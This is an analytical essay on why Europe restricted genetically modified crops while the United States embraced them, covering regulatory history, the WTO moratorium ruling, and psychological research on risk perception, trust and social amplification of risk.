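# How the Order of Harms and Benefits Shapes Technology Regulation: Genetically Modified Crops and AI

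## How Europe and the United States came to regulate genetically modified crops differently

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes breeders have added to or altered in a laboratory, rather than by crossing two parent plants and keeping the best offspring. American farmers began planting GM maize, cotton and soybeans commercially in 1996, and now use GM varieties on more than 90% of the land they plant with those crops. The European Union (EU) allows farmers to grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, and farmers in only two countries grow it. Yet much the same firms offered seeds in both markets, and the EU's scientific advisers, like the American agencies, generally found the crops they reviewed acceptably safe.

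There are four competing explanations for this divergence. According to the Order account, Europeans noticed the alleged harms of GM crops before any benefits, and this order pushed their governments towards strict and lasting rules. According to the Amplification account, media, experts, campaigners and agencies made the risks seem larger in Europe and smaller in America, and regulation followed those perceptions. According to the Interest account, the rules reflect the interests of the firms, farmers and retailers who stood to gain or lose from them. According to the Institution account, the rules depend on who has the power to make or block decisions and how a country usually handles uncertain risk. All four explanations must fit the chronology, but the chronology alone cannot show which is right.

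### What the first GM crops did, and for whom

Ordinary crossing works only between related plants. Recombinant DNA methods let a breeder take a useful gene from a plant, an animal or a microbe and insert it into a crop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered this more precise than older methods. But its *Statement of Policy* (1992) also noted that the new DNA lands semi-randomly in the plant's chromosomes, often in several copies. Breeders therefore still have to cross the altered plant back to its parent line and test the result at many sites over many seasons.

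Two traits have dominated genetically modified crops from the start. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that would normally kill them, so a farmer can spray the whole field while the crop is growing. Insect-resistant crops use a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to make a protein that kills particular pests, such as the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel through maize stalks.

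The direct gains went to farmers, who got simpler weed control and lost less to insects, and to the companies that sold the seed. The innovation scholar Tait, in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, traces the choice of traits to the pesticide industry, which did most of the development. By the mid-1980s many of its products were off patent and cheap, and new ones were hard to find. Monsanto, which made the weedkiller glyphosate, could sell a farmer both the chemical and the seed that tolerated it. Tait thinks food and seed companies would have set other priorities had they led the work. Shoppers buying soybean oil got nothing new that they could see or taste. There were exceptions, such as the slower-ripening tomatoes and more nutritious proteins that the FDA's scientists described in 1992, and the tomato did reach the shops. But few American fields ever grew crops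 engineered for anything other than herbicide tolerance or insect resistance.

### What it means for a rule to be strict

A precautionary regime restricts a technology, or requires approval before its use, without proof of harm. Stringency is how much a rule demands in practice, judged by its scope, its penalties, whether it requires approval before use, and whether it is in force. Both are hard to measure because the law, the approvals officials grant under it, and the area farmers plant can change independently. Between 1997 and 2000, the EU's main statute on GM crops hardly changed, while approvals went from few to none. Planted area is the easiest of these to count, but it also depends on whether farmers want the seed. Insect-resistant maize is profitable only where the insects are a problem, and American farmers' use of it also rises and falls with infestations.

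Some American rules also meet the definition of a precautionary regime. The agricultural lawyer Grossman points out in *Protecting Health, Environment and Agriculture* that developers must get their crops through an official evaluation in both Europe and the United States. Most GM plants start out as "regulated articles" in the United States because they might harbour a plant pest, and nobody may sell them until the Department of Agriculture has reviewed them and lifted that status. The two systems differ in what triggers a review, how hard it is to pass, and how many governments have a say in it.

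### The United States: existing laws for a new technique

In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group of federal agencies to decide whether genetic engineering needed its own law. The group concluded that it mostly did not. The resulting policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (June 1986), relies on existing statutes. Those statutes cover uses, such as food or pesticides, and the framework assigns each GM product to an agency based on its use, with much less regard for how it was made. Lawyers call this a product-based approach.

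The working group gave practical reasons for relying on existing laws. These could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could, and GM products had so many uses that a single statute looked unworkable. The group also considered the economics. It wanted enough regulation to ensure safety without "impeding the growth of an infant industry", and the White House statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1986) describes the United States as the world leader in biotechnology. The group did want additional requirements for some microbes, which can multiply and spread unseen, but it found the authority for them in existing laws.

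In the United States, the Department of Agriculture regulated the growing of GM plants, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides, and the FDA regulated food. On 29 May 1992, the FDA announced that it would regulate food from GM plants by an approach "identical in principle" to the one it used for traditionally bred varieties. Under ordinary food law, producers must make sure their food is safe, and the agency can act against unsafe food on the market. The FDA would require formal approval beforehand only if the modification added a substance different enough from normal food components to raise a real question of safety. Such a substance would count as a food additive. Otherwise, companies with doubts could consult the agency informally, and the FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes these consultations as voluntary. Calgene, a Californian company,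 requested the first consultation, about its slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato. In 1994 the FDA found the tomato as safe as other tomatoes and did not require a label telling shoppers how it was made.

The United States also loosened its controls on field trials. From 1993 a developer could run most trials after notifying the Department of Agriculture, without a full permit, as long as the plant posed no unfamiliar risk. According to Grossman, the department authorised almost 19,000 notifications and 4,300 permits between 1987 and 2007.

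Commercial planting followed in 1996 and spread quickly. According to the US Department of Agriculture's survey *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant seed covered 17% of American soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025. Insect-resistant maize spread more slowly, from about 8% of maize land in 1997 to 19% in 2000 and 87% now.

### Europe: a law for the technique

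In Europe, by contrast, review depended on the method used to alter an organism. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination, and it required written consent before anyone released such an organism, even in a trial plot. It exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to provoke random mutations. A breeder therefore needed consent under the directive to release a herbicide-tolerant plant made by inserting a gene, but not one that got the same trait through mutagenesis. This approach is process-based, though Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* (2026) rightly treats "process-based" and "product-based" as ends of a spectrum.

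A company that wanted to sell a GM seed sent a dossier, including an environmental risk assessment, to the authorities of one member state. They had 90 days to reject it or pass it on with a favourable opinion. The other states then had 60 days to object. If none did, the first state consented and the seed could be sold throughout the Community. If a state objected and the authorities could not agree, the European Commission (the EU's executive) sent a draft decision to a committee of national representatives, who voted by qualified majority, with larger countries holding more votes. If the committee did not back the draft, it went to the member states' ministers. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission was to adopt the draft anyway.

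Once a crop had consent, a state could keep it out only under Article 16, which allowed a government with "justifiable reasons" to consider the product a risk to ban it provisionally on its own territory. The Community would then rule on the ban within three months.

In the preamble the ministers cited the principle of preventive action and the risk that differing national rules would distort the common market. Europe began requiring approval before use in 1990, six years before GM crops arrived there in bulk and the British government linked mad cow disease to a fatal human illness. Tait, who interviewed managers at the time, reports that companies at first cooperated willingly, because they expected strict oversight to reassure the public and expected officials to relax it as evidence of safety built up. By the mid-1990s they were lobbying for something closer to the American model.

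### From the soybean ships to the halt in approvals

The first American soybean harvest to include GM beans reached Europe late in 1996. GM beans made up about 2% of the crop, and exporters had mixed them with the rest without labelling them. The EU had approved the import, but EuroCommerce, the retailers' association, demanded that the Americans separate GM and conventional beans, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes because it could not get a guarantee that the beans were GM-free. In December the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from a Swiss company over the objections of several governments, and the following April the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend the approval.

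National governments then began to use Article 16 to restrict GM crops that already had EU consent. Austria and Luxembourg did so from 1997, and France followed later. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two types of maize, but that the Commission was unlikely to take the banning countries to court soon. The bans were legally provisional, but some lasted for years.

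The decisive meeting took place in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999, a few months after British newspaper coverage of GM food had peaked. After some 20 hours, the environment ministers agreed to tighten the directive but rejected a French call for a formal moratorium, which the British had argued would be illegal. Twelve of the fifteen governments still put their intentions in writing, in two statements preserved in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary record. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain, and pressed the Commission to draft those rules without delay. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain, which was already growing GM maize, promised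 to authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. This was close to the strongest form of precaution, since nobody can demonstrate the absence of every adverse effect.

The declaration had no legal force, but it could stop the approval procedure partly because of the committee's voting rules. A favourable opinion needed 62 of 87 weighted votes, and the five governments that wanted a suspension held 30, leaving at most 57 in favour. Under the directive, the Commission could still have waited out the three months after a deadlock and approved the crop alone. It did not, even though it did not see a general suspension as the way forward, as CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999) records. The halt therefore depended on the Commission's restraint as much as on the five governments' votes. The trade scholars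 Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call it a political decision, and politicians at the time hardly disguised that. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that it would be "a de facto moratorium" that ministers could not legally call by that name, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

Because the halt was informal, the sources disagree about when it began. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), a trade press report from the week of the meeting, notes that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. The United States and Canada, when they complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), dated the moratorium from October 1998, counting biotech products in general. The WTO's judges chose June 1999, the month of the declarations. A Commission spokesman, quoted in The Independent at the time, described the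 declaration as underlining "what is current practice". This favours the earlier dates, since it suggests that approvals had stopped well before any government announced a halt.

### New rules, and a ruling against the old delay

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) dates from 12 March 2001 and fully replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002. It still regulated crops based on the method used to make them, but added conditions. A British minister listed these during the negotiations (UK Parliament, 1999): consents that last at most ten years, the phasing out of antibiotic marker genes that could harm health or the environment, and clear timetables for decisions. Developers use marker genes to find the cells that have taken up the new DNA. The directive, as amended, still governs GM crops, though a 2026 law treats some gene-edited plants separately.

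Approvals did not resume when it passed, because the governments behind the halt were still waiting for the labelling and tracing rules. The EU published those rules in two regulations in October 2003. One created a single authorisation procedure for GM food and feed. The other required companies to pass records of GM ingredients down the supply chain. Food made from GM crops now had to carry a label even if no modified DNA remained in it, as in refined oil. Approvals resumed in 2004, mostly for import.

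By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the EU to the WTO, whose panel issued its reports on 29 September 2006. The EU had "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, but according to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that one had run from June 1999 to August 2003. The end date is only the month the panel was established. The panel found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 products the complainants listed. It also ruled against all the national bans in the case because none rested on a proper risk assessment. There were nine of these bans, in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, according to a farm lobby's account, the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*. But the panel did not condemn the EU's approval system, and it rejected the complainants' other claims about the moratorium. The EU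 could therefore go on requiring consent for each crop before use, and it did so.

### What grows where

In 2008, according to Grossman, American farmers planted 62.5 million hectares of GM crops, and farmers in seven EU countries planted about 108,000. The American area has since grown and the European area has shrunk. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) puts the American area at 75.4 million hectares in 2024, and AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026) reports a 0.2% decline in 2025. ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes biotech crops, gives a higher American figure for 2024, 79.9 million hectares. ANSES, the French food safety agency, puts the EU's area at 70,317 hectares in 2024, up from 48,225 in 2023, with 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal. On either American estimate, the United States planted more than a thousand times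 as much as the EU in 2024.

The only genetically modified crop grown in Europe is MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in April 1998, just before approvals stopped. Many governments do not allow even this maize. *USDA* (2021), published on the Genetic Literacy Project's website, which is sympathetic to the technology, quotes a US Department of Agriculture report that counted bans in all or parts of nineteen EU countries.

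The EU allows imports of some GM crops that its farmers may not plant, such as soybeans for livestock feed. The Commission had approved more than 30 GM food and feed products for sale well before the WTO ruling became final, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). Spain, for example, is both the EU's main grower of GM crops and a major buyer of GM feed, as Guerrero (2025) reports for the US government in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*.

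## The view that harms seen before benefits lead to strict rules

The Order account holds that the sequence in which people see a technology's harms and benefits itself affects how strict the rules are. Two technologies with the same harms and the same benefits can therefore end up under different rules because of what people saw first. This is a narrower claim than that a technology with obvious harms and no obvious benefits will face strict rules, which almost anyone would expect.

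GM crops in Europe look like a good case for this view, since the first imports arrived during the mad cow crisis. The alleged harm was vivid, widely reported and easy to blame on someone, while the benefit was spread so thinly over so many people that few noticed it.

### When the order of events can matter

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people start with even odds (a 50% probability) that a new technology is good. An alarming signal, such as a food scare, divides those odds by 3, and a reassuring signal, such as years of safe use, multiplies them by 3. If the alarm comes first, the odds fall to 1 to 3 (25%), and the reassurance then brings them back to even. If the reassurance comes first, the odds rise to 3 to 1 (75%), and the alarm then brings them back to even.

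Suppose that a regulator restricts the technology whenever the probability falls below 40%, and that a restricted technology produces no further reassuring signals because hardly anyone is using it.

| Illustration | After the first signal | After the second signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm first, no regulator | 25% | 50% | No rule |
| Benefit first, no regulator | 75% | 50% | No rule |
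| Harm first, with regulator | 25% | None arrives, so still 25% | Restricted |
| Benefit first, with regulator | 75% | 50% | Unrestricted |

With a regulator, the same two signals lead to opposite outcomes, even if the regulator reasons well. If the probabilities are accurate, three in four technologies with a 25% chance of being good are bad, so restricting them is sensible. The loss comes from the fourth, which stays restricted because nobody gathers the evidence that would clear it.

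Order can also matter without any regulator, if the first signal changes how people weigh the second. Suppose reassurance only doubles the odds for people who are already alarmed, and an alarm only halves them for people who already think well of the technology. People who see the harm first then end at 40%, and people who see the benefit first end at 60%. A general bias towards bad news does not make order matter. If an alarm always divides the odds by 3 and a reassurance always doubles them, both sequences end at 40%.

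So the Order account needs evidence either that first impressions change how people interpret later news, or that governments decide after the first signal and, by doing so, prevent the second from arriving. Psychologists have mostly studied first impressions, while lawyers and political scientists have more to say about the timing of decisions.

### Feelings that tie risk to benefit

People tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. One would expect the opposite pattern, since people generally put up with a dangerous activity only if it does them some good. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked these ratings to whether people liked the activity. People who liked it rated its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it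 did the reverse.

Another possible explanation was that people rating a risk first subtracted the benefits, and so gave a net judgement on both scales. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to show that feeling influenced these judgements. They used "affect heuristic" to mean a shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it.

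In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest took as long as they liked. The researchers expected hurried people to rely more on feeling. For each item, they correlated the two ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The correlations for pesticides were −0.47 and −0.07. A second measure, which compared items within each student's ratings, showed a smaller gap (−0.45 against −0.33) that only bordered on statistical significance.

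The second experiment is more directly relevant to public alarms. More than 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one kind of paragraph, which presented the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not mention benefits.

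The averages conceal how often the predicted effects did not occur. The paragraphs shifted the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved the opposite way, as the researchers had predicted, in just 45% of trials. It did not change in 31% and moved the same way in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same main effect. Paragraphs about high risk lowered the benefit rating by about 1.0 points, and paragraphs about low risk raised it by about 0.7. Praise for a technology's benefits lowered the risk rating by about 0.6. But people who read that a technology had little benefit rated its benefits lower without rating it as riskier. An alarm about GM food could thus have made people see it as both riskier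 and less beneficial, whereas news that it was of little use would have lowered only its perceived benefit.

Neither team showed that feeling was the cause. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". A more serious problem for the Order account is that neither team varied the order of the information. Each participant read about either risks or benefits, not both. The nearest evidence on sequence comes from work they cite by Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), who found that people's existing feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new information about it. People judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power partly because they already felt worse about it. This kind of effect can produce different results from different sequences, such as 40% in one and 60% in the other.

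### Losing trust and winning it back

Few shoppers can test a soybean for themselves, so how much they believe a reassurance depends on whether they trust the people giving it. Slovic argued in 1993, based on research on nuclear energy, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Negative events changed people's reported trust far more than positive ones did, a pattern he called the asymmetry principle. If he is right, a regulator who mishandles one scare will need many years without another to regain the public's trust.

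Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the principle on GM food by surveying 396 people in Britain. Negative events again had the greater impact. This may have been because bad news carries more information than good news, or because most Britons already opposed GM food and people might accept whatever news suits their existing opinion. The results mostly fitted the second explanation, since people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events in line with those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more impact than good news.

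A pure bias towards bad news lowers people's opinion of a technology whether harms or benefits come first. The order matters only if people interpret each event through the opinion they already have, which gives a lasting advantage to whoever shapes that opinion. For most of the people in the survey, the evidence therefore fits the Order account better than Slovic's original principle, but it does not show how they formed their opinions.

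Other tests have made trust look less fragile. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which people's initial level of trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) expected the asymmetry to be weaker for news about a manager's general policies than for news about particular events. In a related working paper, *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, Eiser and White found that news about policies moves trust more than news about events does, and that one type of error raises trust. In an experiment on GM organisations, Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues found that people trusted both universities and companies more after learning that the industry used open research practices (*Open and transparent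 research practices and public perceptions of the trustworthiness*).

Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, warns that most work on trust relies on surveys, which reveal little about causes, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people concerned. People in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey ranked labelling among the main preconditions for trusting the regulation of GM crops. The EU tightened its labelling rules in 2003, yet the share of Europeans who disagreed that GM food should be encouraged rose from 57% in 2005 to 61% in 2010, according to figures in Lucht (2015), *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*.

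### Alarm that feeds on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the best-known account of how alarm can grow without new evidence. It builds on the finding that people think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall examples of it. People who know little about a risk also treat other people's apparent belief as evidence, and some hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. Each person who joins in makes the danger easier to recall, which persuades more people. Officials then face demands to act before anyone has examined the original claim.

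Order matters a great deal when opinions spread from person to person, because later speakers partly repeat earlier ones. Ten people voicing the same worry may be passing on one person's judgement. Enthusiasm could in principle spread the same way, but enthusiasts need a benefit to talk about, and the first GM crops gave European shoppers none.

Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, describes something close to a cascade in France. The French parliament debated GM organisms in 1992, but discussion stayed within a fairly small group until the American imports arrived in late 1996. Campaign groups then spread warnings through press releases, mailing lists and websites. Bonny argues that people came to see some of this material as reliable, including partial or biased claims, because they encountered it repeatedly. The groups also had reason to continue, as the campaign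 helped to rescue Greenpeace's French branch, which had been short of money and members.

Bonny worked from public debates, press articles and published polls, and so could not measure how many people repetition persuaded. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) found much less change in opinion when they held 55 focus groups in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. Between September 1998 and October 1999 the public controversy grew sharply in Britain and France, yet people in the groups kept using much the same arguments. The arguments also differed little between countries, although the amount of press coverage differed a lot. This counts against a simple cascade in which coverage creates opinion, but it is consistent with a weaker version in which most people already had doubts and the controversy gave them a reason to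 act on them.

### Organised losers and scattered winners

Public worry alone does not produce rules. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulatory politics by whether the costs and benefits of a policy fall on a few people or on many. A few people who each stand to lose a lot have more reason to organise than many people who each stand to gain a little, even if the gains add up to more.

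The gains from GM crops are an example of benefits that nobody campaigns for. Lucht, who works for a Swiss industry association, cites estimates that without GM varieties world prices would be about 5.8% higher for maize and 9.6% higher for soybeans. In many cases consumers get more than half of the total economic gain, but they get it as slightly cheaper food, with no sign on the packet that GM crops contributed. The French opponents, however, included organic farming associations and the farmers' union Confédération Paysanne, whose members had reason to care about how their neighbours farmed.

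Order matters in Wilson's argument because a technology gains many of its defenders only after people have started to use it. Within a few years, most American soybean land was planted with GM seed, so a ban would have taken away something farmers already had, whereas European farmers would have lost only the prospect of using it. In one survey that Lucht cites, over half of German farmers said they would be keen to grow GM oilseed rape, but interest in a seed they had never planted was a weak basis for a political movement.

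This argument has two problems. First, not all the gains were diffuse, since the seed companies stood to make a great deal of money and lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. Second, early benefits did not always protect a crop. Romanian farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant GM soybeans in 1999, and by 2006 these covered 137,000 hectares, 68% of the country's soybean land. When Romania joined the EU in 2007, farmers who had organised their farms around the crop had to give it up because the EU had not authorised it for planting. The country's total soybean area fell by 70% within two years.

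### How a restriction keeps itself in place

Lock-in is the tendency of a rule to last because it creates its own defenders or prevents contrary evidence from appearing. In the worked example, lock-in keeps the harm-first technology at 25%. Without it, the Order account could explain why rules are strict but not why they last.

Restriction can cut off reassurance, and people may also take it as proof of danger. In Britain, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that it would use no GM ingredients. Other chains followed, mainly to protect their competitive position. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports that people in British focus groups took these withdrawals as confirmation that they had been unknowingly eating unsafe food for years. In the worked example, this would be a second alarm,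 lowering the odds from 1:3 to 1:9, or 10%. One reassuring signal would then raise the probability only to 25%, still below the regulator's threshold.

The withdrawals also left European shoppers with almost no chance to find out whether they minded GM food. Researchers have tested this at roadside stalls by selling identical fruit labelled "organic", "conventional" or "spray-free GM". According to Lucht, the GM label took about 20% of sales when all three cost the same. With a 15% discount on the GM fruit and a 15% premium on the organic, its share rose to 36% in Germany and 43% in Sweden. When Germans were given the same choice in a questionnaire, only 12% said they would buy the GM fruit. Opinion polls may therefore overstate how firmly Europeans would refuse GM food in a shop. The trials were small, though, the GM fruit was sold as spray-free, and most shoppers still chose something else.

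Lock-in can extend beyond the countries that make the rules. In 2004, Monsanto stopped developing a herbicide-tolerant wheat that it was close to selling, so it is unknown whether the wheat would have changed people's opinions. American and Canadian wheat producers had pressed Monsanto to stop because they feared losing foreign customers (Moschini 2008, *Biotechnology and the Development of Food Markets*).

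Despite European restrictions, evidence of safe use kept reaching scientific advisers, but voters saw almost none of it. By the mid-2010s, Europe imported around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy products for animal feed each year, and less than 15% of this was certified GM-free. European farmers bought the feed willingly, and scientists could study the animals that ate it. But the meat and milk from those animals needed no GM label, so shoppers did not notice they had been relying on GM crops for years.

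### Seven uses of one technique

The best evidence on European opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a survey that the European Commission runs in every member state. In 1999 interviewers asked 16,082 people about seven uses of biotechnology: genetic tests for inherited disease, medicines made by GM bacteria, bacteria that clean up oil, cloned human cells for patients, cloned animals, GM crops and GM food. For each one, people said whether it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

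Gaskell found that Europeans had no general objection to biotechnology. They strongly supported the medical uses and the clean-up bacteria, were neutral about GM crops, and opposed GM food and animal cloning. Across the seven uses, people saw the applications they considered less useful as riskier and less acceptable. Gaskell concluded that people must see an application as useful before they will support it, and called the lack of usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods.

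Most people with a full set of opinions fell into one of three groups. Some saw a use as beneficial and safe and supported it, some thought it risky but supported it anyway, and some opposed it as useless, risky and wrong. The table gives Gaskell's figures for the four uses covered by the surveys in both 1996 and 1999, as percentages of the three groups combined.

| Use | Supported as safe, 1999 | Supported despite risk, 1999 | Opposed, 1999 | Opposed, 1996 |
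|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests | 51 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Medicines | 40 | 47 | 13 | 9 |
| GM crops | 34 | 33 | 34 | 21 |
| GM food | 22 | 25 | 53 | 39 |

The largest group for medicines thought them risky but still wanted them. This is an exception to the affect heuristic, because their good opinion of the benefits did not lead them to dismiss the risks. Even people who supported GM food had some unease about it, and half of those who thought it safe also agreed that it threatens the natural order.

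The jump in opposition to GM food from 39% to 53% came more from Europeans losing enthusiasm than from their turning against it. Those percentages cover only respondents who fell into one of the three groups, and in 1999 fewer than half did so for food. As a share of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters of both kinds fell from 32% to 21%.

In focus groups, people could explain what they meant by usefulness. Participants in the five-country study by Marris and colleagues asked why anyone needed GM organisms, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. They did not demand zero risk, and expected any new technology to have unforeseen effects. They were sceptical that the promised benefits would arrive, and thought the industry's talk of feeding the world was manipulative. Danish focus groups from the same period raised freedom of choice, respect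 for nature and democratic control over technology. The Danes found helping poor countries the most persuasive argument for GM crops, though many doubted that the benefits would reach those countries. In both studies, people asked whether a crop met a social need, a harder test to pass than whether a farmer could profit.

### Usefulness or order?

This evidence suggests a simpler explanation than the Order account. Perhaps Europeans rejected GM food because it was no use to them, and would have done so whatever they had heard first. In the same year, after the same food scares, the same people accepted genetic modification in medicine. If early alarm had caused them to reject GM food, they would probably have rejected genetically engineered insulin too.

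Defenders of the Order account can reasonably reply that alarm itself lowers perceived usefulness, at least in part. The experiments on risk and benefit showed this effect, and Frewer's surveys in Britain found that perceived benefit stayed low after the worst of the publicity had passed. GM food was no less useful in 1999 than in 1996, yet support for it fell by a third. Usefulness to shoppers also cannot explain the gap between Europe and America, because American shoppers gained no more from GM food than Europeans did. Yet polls cited by Bonny found that more Americans were willing than unwilling to buy it between 1997 and 2002, although the questions emphasized its advantages.

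The Eurobarometer results are also hard to explain with the simple version of the usefulness argument. Interviewers described GM crops as resistant to insects, which helps farmers, and GM food as higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste, which would help shoppers. Yet people liked the crops better. Gaskell attributes this to mad cow disease and other food scares, and to the lack of labels, which left people unable to choose. Like the Order account, this explanation relies on what happened before GM food arrived, but the earlier harm came from a different technology.

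Answers to the two cloning questions are evidence against this view. Both questions were asked after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, when press coverage moved within three days from animal cloning to eugenics and designer babies. Neither of the uses they covered had yet helped anyone. Europeans rejected cloning animals to produce medicines in their milk, but despite the early alarm they gave moderate support to cloning human cells to replace a patient's diseased ones, the use they could most easily imagine needing.

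Medicine does not have the benefit-first history that the Order account would lead one to expect. Scientists worried about recombinant DNA almost as soon as they had invented it. According to Moschini, they observed a temporary voluntary moratorium and discussed the hazards at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, after which the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines. The first human insulin from GM bacteria went on sale in 1982. By the mid-1990s researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most scientists no longer shared the early fears. The alarm thus came seven years before the benefit, but it did not lead to lasting restrictions.

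Seeing GM medicines work does not explain why most Europeans liked them, since Marris and colleagues found that few participants knew such medicines were already on sale. People preferred medical uses partly because of the personal benefit, but also because they thought doctors and drug regulators tested products better, told patients more and gave them more choice. Medicine's good reputation seems to have helped GM insulin, just as farming's bad reputation hurt GM food.

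The Order account can explain the history of insulin, but only in a narrower form. The scientists who paused their experiments in the 1970s soon resumed them under guidelines, so reassuring evidence kept coming, and the research eventually produced a drug that patients needed. This corresponds to a regulator in the worked example who restricts a technology without cutting off the second signal. European shoppers, however, rarely encountered GM food, and the products on offer would have given them little reason to change their minds if they had. The European case is therefore a poor test of whether order matters more than usefulness, because Europeans saw alleged harms but never reached the point where benefits should have followed. The comparison with medicine suggests that early alarm leads to lasting rules mainly when the rules also keep people from using, and perhaps coming to want, the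 product.

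## The view that society amplifies some risks and plays down others

The Order account concerns what happens once people have noticed a harm before a benefit. It does little to explain why one alleged harm leads the news for more than a week while another, which kills far more people, gets almost no coverage. The Amplification account begins with that question. On this view, people learn about most risks second-hand, from scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends.

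In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. Their colleagues included Slovic, the psychologist behind much of the research on feeling and trust. Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would do. By that measure, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was small, because the researchers thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation of the whole industry and increased opposition to nuclear power.

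### From an event to its ripples

The framework starts with a risk event, which makes a risk visible, such as an accident, a leak or a report of exposure to something harmful. Most people hear of it through amplification stations, the people and organizations that receive a risk signal, alter it and pass it on. Even a newspaper reader who mentions a story to a neighbour is a station. A station notices some signals and ignores others, interprets them, attaches values to them and checks its interpretation with friends or colleagues. It then decides whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.

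The alteration can begin before journalists are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. As a result, politicians, the press and the public heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

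Amplification happens in two stages, first as information about a risk spreads and then as society responds to it. Kasperson and colleagues named four properties of information that can enlarge a risk in the first stage. Heavy coverage does so even when it is balanced, because it reminds people of earlier failures and because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatisation makes an event easier to remember, as when reports during the Three Mile Island accident said that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. Words and images also carry symbolic meaning, and many people associate nuclear energy with the mushroom cloud. The researchers suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to change a message.

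Later experiments support parts of this view. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 articles published since 2003. In one experiment it describes, Moussaïd and others passed messages about a risk along chains of ten people, and the messages became shorter and less accurate. In another, by Popovic and others, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they passed the information on. So an anxious public does not necessarily amplify a new risk.

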